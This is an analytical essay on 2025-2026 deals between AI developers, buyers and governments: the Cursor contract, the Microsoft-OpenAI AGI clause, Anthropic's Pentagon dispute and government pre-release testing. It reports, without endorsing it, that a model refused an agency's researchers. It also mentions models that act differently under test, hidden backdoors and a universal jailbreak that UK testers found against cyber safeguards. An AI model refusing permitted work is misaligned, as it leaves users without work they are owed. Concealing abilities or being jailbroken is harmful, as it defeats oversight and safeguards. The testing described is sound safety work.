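Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about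 eleven weeks, but said it would not supply Cursor with future models. The notice period therefore protected Cursor's existing product, but not its ability to keep up with rivals.

Cursor had a fairly strong fallback. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Azure or Bedrock. But Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure".

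OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it temporarily extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), which appeared after SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Grok Build keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement also strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. The companies disclosed neither the financial terms nor how the protections work.

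OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may want the revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either guess. OpenAI might have feared misuse until it obtained better protections, or it might have used the deadline to get better terms. The public facts fit both explanations. Either way, the right to cancel after a change of control gave OpenAI a chance to renegotiate that it would not otherwise have had.

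### A contract that depended on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Making a right depend on a future event can help two sides who disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the rights after AGI would be worth 20 to whichever company held them. Microsoft puts the chance of AGI during the licence at 10%, and OpenAI puts it at 50%. Microsoft then expects to lose 2 by giving up those rights, and OpenAI expects to gain 10. If OpenAI offers a concession worth 5 in return, both expect to gain from the deal.

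A clause that ends or changes a licensee's rights when an event occurs needs an event that outsiders can verify and neither side controls. The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft met neither condition. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. This gave OpenAI a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, which it could use as leverage in other negotiations.

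The companies tried several ways to define the event more precisely. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a press report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but a narrow product could be very profitable, and the two sides could still argue about how much a system could earn.

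In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on such a declaration. According to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. Its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the experts would still have had to apply a disputed concept with billions of dollars at stake.

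Six months later the companies replaced the remaining conditions with dates. The table compares the October terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
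| Sale of OpenAI's API products | Only on Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | On any cloud |

OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026) all take this to mean the AGI clause is gone, although OpenAI's announcement leaves unclear what happened to the panel and to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

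Exclusivity had become expensive for OpenAI by then. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that Microsoft hinted it might dispute. The April agreement let OpenAI sell through Amazon and gave Microsoft payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early. Fixed dates are much easier to enforce, but the terms no longer adjust if AGI arrives earlier than the parties expect. If it arrived in 2027, OpenAI could have to keep paying for three more years.

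### What buyers learn about safety

Commercial licences mostly help the developer check on the buyer. OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX, for example, gives OpenAI more control over how SpaceX uses models and outputs. An ordinary buyer learns little about a model's safety beyond what the developer publishes in its system card and technical documentation. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic don't guarantee accurate answers.

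Business customers get some audit rights, but these mainly concern data. European privacy law requires a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf to let the customer audit that processing. Developers also share reports from outside auditors on their information security. A bank can use these reports to check how a developer stores the bank's customer records, but not to find out whether the model has hidden dangerous abilities or behaves differently when it detects a test. EU law also entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to documentation of its capabilities and limits, which is much less than a right to inspect the model.

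Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft had rights to the model weights, architecture and fine-tuning code, which an evaluator would need for white-box testing. Neither company's public account of the partnership mentions a duty to carry out such tests or publish the results.

Other buyers could bargain for an independent safety audit, but few have much reason to. Suppose an audit would cost a developer 5 million dollars and be worth 10,000 dollars to each of 1,000 customers. It would be worth 10 million dollars in total, twice its cost, but no single customer would give up more than 10,000 dollars in price or other terms to get it, and each would rather another customer made the concession. Buyers can test a model on their own tasks much more cheaply to find out whether it suits their business, though they learn little from those tests about harm to anyone else.

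## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

A government that buys access to a model can also punish a developer that rejects its terms. The US government punished Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed public account and quotes both sides' emails and internal documents.

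### The original terms and the Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

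In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

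Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

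Two days later, Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

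### Who should decide what is acceptable

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Officials also feared that soldiers could die if a model refused a task during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

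Anthropic had a different argument for each restriction. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, might one day be vital to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he objected to gaps in the law. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

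The two sides could therefore appear to agree without being close to a deal. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on the day of Amodei's statement that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But if agencies can legally buy data in bulk, a promise to obey the law would still permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

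Officials also objected to giving a company a say in individual operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the offer may have made its terms less acceptable, because a military can plan around a fixed ban much more easily than around a supplier's decision during an operation.

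### The designation and the lawsuits

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban stopped defence contractors from using Claude even for civilian work. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

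Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the designation before her concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

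The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April because it was reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require a hostile motive, and that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law, so the two rulings can stand together.

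The courts also viewed Anthropic's record differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin described what seem to be the same incidents, but in her account the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic promptly fixed the problem, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

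On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, and there appear to be no reports of an appeal against Lin's final ruling.

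| Government action | What it restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | Unlawful under the California ruling |
| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors' dealings with Anthropic of any kind | Unlawful under the California ruling |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law | Anthropic's part in contracts for national security systems | Unlawful under the California ruling |
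| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Anthropic's products in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force; request for a rehearing pending |

Contractors may therefore use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work. As of September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

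### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. In July it said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If this summary is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses it had disputed with Anthropic.

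Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater". Whether he was right depends on contract wording that OpenAI's summary leaves out. A contract could always forbid using a model to direct autonomous weapons, or forbid it only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires a human decision. The narrower ban would let OpenAI announce a limit without taking any decision away from the government.

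Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. This suggests that both companies accepted the lawful-use clause, but it is unclear whether they also obtained limits like OpenAI's.

### Who can check how the Pentagon uses a model

Once Claude is running on a classified system, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Only the Pentagon, and perhaps some of its contractors, could therefore check whether the Pentagon was following Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic's security clearance let it support classified projects but did not entitle it to inspect how the Pentagon used Claude.

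The Pentagon can't be certain what it is buying. It and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, but the tests may miss a backdoor. Michael at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no means of doing so, the government argued instead that the company might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. Yet it conceded in the California court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic.

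### Why the talks broke down

There may have been no terms that both sides would accept. Hegseth insisted on access for every lawful purpose and said this position would never change, while Anthropic claimed that giving up its last two restrictions would defeat its founding purpose. Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon replace Claude suggest that he preferred losing the contract to conceding. He noted that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so the Pentagon had some evidence that the company would sacrifice revenue for its principles.

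But the two sides had worked together under the same restrictions for about two years, and OpenAI's terms suggest that suitable wording existed. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". The email is the best evidence that a deal was possible, but it isn't conclusive. Michael may have exaggerated to secure a last concession. Anthropic may also have become willing to accept terms that it would have rejected before the government punished it.

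Each side may also have expected the other to give way. Anthropic may have thought the Pentagon was bluffing, because the Pentagon depended on Claude for important work and no American company had ever received the supply-chain label. Officials might have doubted that Anthropic would risk billions of dollars in revenue over two uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want. Both sides had argued their case in public by then, so neither could retreat without embarrassment.

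Both sides gave clear warnings, which weakens this explanation. Before the deadline, a senior official told Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American. Hegseth described the punishment in the meeting on 24 February, and Amodei publicly rejected his terms the day before the deadline. When Trump announced the ban 73 minutes early, he gave up any remaining chance of a last-minute concession. The threat could hardly have surprised Anthropic, though the company may still have underestimated how likely the government was to carry it out.

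Parnell's assurances may have failed to satisfy Anthropic partly because they were social media posts, and Anthropic could not have found out if the Pentagon later changed its mind. The Pentagon had a similar reason to worry about hidden changes to Claude. But both problems existed before 2026 and had not prevented the earlier contracts. OpenAI presumably has the same difficulty, unless its contract lets it see more than Anthropic could. The difficulty of verification probably made a compromise less valuable to both sides, but it probably did not prevent one.

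Concern about later deals fits more of the facts. Suppose the Pentagon would lose 1 unit of value by promising to avoid two uses, and 5 units by losing Claude. It would make the promise if this were its only AI contract. But if it expected the promise to lead four other developers to demand their own restrictions, each taking away another 2 units, it would lose 9 in total by promising and would do better to give up Claude. This could explain why officials refused to rule out uses that they said they didn't want. Hegseth's January order set one rule for all suppliers, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged others to ask for one. Anthropic had a similar concern, because other governments could demand the same if it dropped its limits for the Pentagon.

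OpenAI's limits seem to count against this explanation, since they could also serve as a precedent. But they would be a much weaker precedent if they mostly restate existing law and policy, because the Pentagon would not have conceded that a supplier may forbid something lawful. The dispute may therefore have been more about who had the authority to rule out the two uses than about the uses themselves.

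Lin reached a different conclusion about the punishment, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and might still have quietly signed a contract afterwards. In a separate case, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. A government can make an example of a company to punish a critic or to deter other suppliers, so the public record can't show how much each motive mattered.

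It also cannot show either side's reservation value. Nobody outside the talks knows whether Michael had authority to accept the terms he called "very close", how much worse the Pentagon thought its other models were, or what compromise Amodei would have accepted on surveillance alone. The figures Anthropic gave the court are uncertain too. It estimated that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it was seeking an injunction and had reason to emphasise the harm.

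### How the punishment changed the fallbacks

Normally, a developer that rejects a buyer's terms loses only that buyer's business. For Anthropic, this would have been a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. The government's threat also put at risk its business with other agencies and with private companies that worked with the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

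Such a threat improves a government's bargaining position more when the courts are more likely to uphold it. Suppose Anthropic valued its two restrictions at $1 billion, and refusing to drop them would cost it a $0.2 billion contract, plus a $3 billion penalty if the courts upheld the penalty. If there were a 20% chance of the courts upholding it, refusing would cost $0.8 billion on average, and Anthropic would keep its restrictions. At 30%, refusing would cost $1.1 billion on average, and Anthropic would drop them.

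The September ruling made a narrower penalty much more credible. The Pentagon can exclude a developer from its contracts, and from its contractors' work on them, without showing that the developer meant harm. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of a supplier could justify a designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so a developer's protection may depend largely on whether the Pentagon trusts it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

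This weakens the position of developers that negotiate after Anthropic, including those that have already obtained limits. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about what counts as directing an autonomous weapon, OpenAI would have to consider the risk of a designation as well as the wording of its contract. Building a restriction into the model does not remove that risk, because the majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason for concern. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If her view doesn't prevail, developers will have less reason to state their limits openly, and some may avoid defence work.

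The Pentagon's alternative to a deal with Anthropic has also improved. In February, replacing Claude meant disrupting systems already in use, so the Pentagon faced something like the hold-up problem that commercial buyers face. Once it has moved its classified work to other suppliers, it can reject Anthropic's terms with much less disruption.

Anthropic has regained some leverage by building a model that the government wants. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to press reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. By 1 December Anthropic had opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams on Amazon's US government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier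 pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four months. Agencies that come to rely on such a model would lose a valuable tool if the government tried to extend the ban again.

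## Government testing before release

Mythos also changed how the US government dealt with other developers. Since 2024 a small office in the Commerce Department had been testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 the White House and the intelligence agencies became involved and began to negotiate over their own access to new models and over who else could use them.

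### What a testing agreement provides

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government institute examine a model before its public release. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes how this works at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets.

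The developer spends staff time and risks a leak. In return, its model is tested by people who may know things that private evaluators are not allowed to know. The developer also keeps the final decision on release, since any improvements it makes after a test are voluntary and the agreements give CAISI no known power to stop a release.

Few developers would sign if the institute could block a release. Suppose releasing a model is worth 1 billion dollars to its developer, and a government test would bring it 20 million in repaired faults and customers' trust, at a cost of 5 million. The developer gains 15 million by agreeing. If the institute could also block the release, and the developer thought there was a 2% chance of this, its expected loss of 20 million would outweigh that gain and it would refuse. Adverse selection would make this worse, since a developer that privately knew its model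 was dangerous would think a block more likely and be the first to refuse.

### The American agreements since 2024

The first agreements were memorandums that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Officials wanted to move away from the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's main work, including its evaluations and voluntary agreements, would stay more or less the same.

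On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect what MeriTalk calls the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, did not announce which clauses had changed.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. This figure may include tests after release, and one model can account for several evaluations, so it isn't comparable with the 30 models that the British institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. The announcement did not disclose the models, the length of the tests, the results or the changes that developers made. It also omitted the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether all five companies accepted the same terms. This secrecy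 may help CAISI negotiate, because it knows what every company has agreed to, while each company may know only its own terms.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. By October the administration had renamed the agency again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

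Repeated dealing builds trust only if a developer keeps dealing with the same people, or at least with an institution that behaves consistently. A developer that has learned to trust CAISI's staff with its secrets may be more cautious with officials who work closer to the president, but those officials may be better able to make promises on behalf of the whole government.

### The British institute

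Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. Its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what such a test can achieve. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The institute also tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting this kind of help. After six hours, its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats those safeguards for more than a single request.

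OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the British institute, which had found the fault, could not properly test that version. The test therefore gave OpenAI a useful warning but did much less to assure the public that the model had been repaired. Transformer also objects that OpenAI had no obligation to act on the findings. A right to retest after a repair would let the institute check the final version without giving it any power over the release, though it would take up more of the time before launch.

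The British institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Its main weakness as a negotiator is that most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. If one of them refuses, the institute can usually only wait and test the public version. The US government can offer developers large contracts and can punish them, as it did Anthropic.

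### The June order

Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some government agencies wanted access too. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House began discussing terms with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk weeks earlier. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities and the White House was considering an executive order on frontier models.

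The administration was divided over how far to go. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that its cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on a plan for intelligence and other agencies to review models before release. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because, he said, he did not support certain aspects (Roll Call, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the revision cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. If a week's delay costs a developer 62 million dollars, as in the earlier example, and release has to wait until the review period ends, this cut would save the developer more than 500 million dollars per model.

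Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order calls for protections against leaks, insider threats and the loss of intellectual property. It also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

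The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, although Taft describes this as a review before public release. The government can therefore have the model before anyone else outside the developer, which is useful if it wants to repair its own systems first. The order also directs officials to speed up the defence of government networks and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The threshold is poorly suited to other dangers, since a model that could help make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be covered.

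The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 4 August the White House showed them to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it had no plans to publish them, according to Fortune (2026). Customers therefore can't tell how demanding the review is, so passing it earns a developer less trust than meeting a public standard would. A developer may also lose little by declining the review, because outsiders may never find out.

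### What refusing the review might cost

The order did not formally change developers' fallback, since a developer can still decline the review and release its model based on its own tests. But the law firm Steptoe points out that taking part comes with incentives, and refusing may also have disadvantages that the order does not mention.

One is the risk of a compulsory system. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A voluntary review that worked well would give Congress less reason to pass such a law.

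This threat is weaker than it looks, because each developer can leave it to the others to prevent the law. Suppose voluntary review costs each of five developers $30 million, and compulsory review would cost each of them $200 million. Suppose also that the chance of compulsory review is 30% if all five refuse voluntary review and 10% if all five take part. If they all take part, each spends $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. But if each developer that takes part lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, taking part saves that developer only $8 million, whatever the others do, so each is better off refusing.

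Pressure on individual developers avoids this problem. The designation of Anthropic was one example. Another came earlier in 2026, when, according to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer that expects its foreign sales to depend on the government's goodwill has a strong reason to volunteer for a review. If the review costs $30 million and refusing it would add a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in foreign sales, the developer does better by taking part, because the expected loss from refusing is $50 million.

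### Who approves a developer's partners

Anthropic chose the early users of Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that the White House had taken over these choices. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes CNBC's report to two people familiar with the matter, who described a new government programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) adds that a central government body would decide which partners could use a new model, and that companies would need its agreement before including them in a launch.

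The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate if developers can stay out of Gold Eagle but need approval for their partners once they join. The June order is milder than either of CNBC's sources suggests, because it provides only for developers to "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners. But developers may still feel compelled to follow the government's suggestions if they fear the consequences of refusing.

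When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it was coordinating with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on Politico's. This is some further evidence that the government had a say in the list. It doesn't show that the government could overrule Anthropic, and CNBC's sources were anonymous.

If the government has a veto, a buyer needs the consent of two parties whose reservation values it can't observe. Suppose early access is worth 10 to a foreign bank and costs Anthropic 4, and the US government would lose 1 from the added risk of a leak. The deal would leave the three better off by 5 in total. The government might still refuse, because it receives no share of the gain and the bank can't simply pay it for its consent. The government could ask for something else, such as a promise to report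 the vulnerabilities the bank finds, but that would take another negotiation.

A veto can also prevent bad deals. A developer has limited reason to consider how a leak from one of its partners would affect everyone else, and intelligence agencies may know that a particular partner's network is insecure. But the agencies might not be able to explain their objection without revealing how they know, so the developer could not tell a well-founded refusal from favouritism.

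### Washington asks to test first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partner countries, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

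Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned this test in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and acknowledged in the same letter that the institute had no access to Anthropic's latest model. The two cases are compatible with a policy of testing in America first, because OpenAI may already have given Astra to the US government when the British institute received it.

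On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about this. The reversal permits developers to share their models but doesn't require it, so Britain still has to negotiate for each one. Britain also has to plan for another reversal, which makes it harder to keep scarce specialists free for a test that may never happen.

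### When two governments compete for first access

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between withholding their models from Britain's respected testing institute and annoying the American government, which could do them much more harm than Britain could. The American government did not try to offer better terms than Britain. Sellers usually gain when buyers compete, and a developer could in principle offer its model first to whichever government promised the quickest test or the strictest confidentiality. Each government's testing institute would then have a reason to demand less than the other.

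Two governments can test the same model at once, because the developer can run as many copies as it likes. Suppose a developer allows 20 working days for testing. If both institutes start together, each has 20 days, but the developer needs enough staff to support both. If the American test comes first and takes 15 days, the British institute has five, which is about what it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the British institute 20 days would delay the release by three weeks, at a cost of about 190 million dollars in the earlier example.

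The American government's wish to test first makes sense only if testing first is itself valuable. It may be valuable for a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, because a government that receives the model early can repair its systems before others learn where the weaknesses are. The government may also worry that an ally's staff or computers will leak them. But Britain uses much of the same software, and leaving an ally's systems exposed for longer could harm the United States too. The American government might get most of the same protection by letting both countries' institutes start together and asking the British to keep any vulnerabilities secret until both countries had repaired them.

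A second test is also useful in itself. If each institute has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, and they work independently, at least one will find it 84% of the time. The second institute adds less if both use the same methods, and more if it is willing to publish what the first keeps secret or if foreign customers distrust a verdict from the US government alone.

Britain could respond to another such request by passing a law that required developers to submit their models. A developer might then face one government that demanded early access and another that asked it to refuse. It could satisfy both by delaying its British release, so Britain might get its test but receive the product later. Britain has shown no sign of planning such a law. Its government replied to the September reports by stressing that it worked closely with the US government and both companies.

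### The White House Accord

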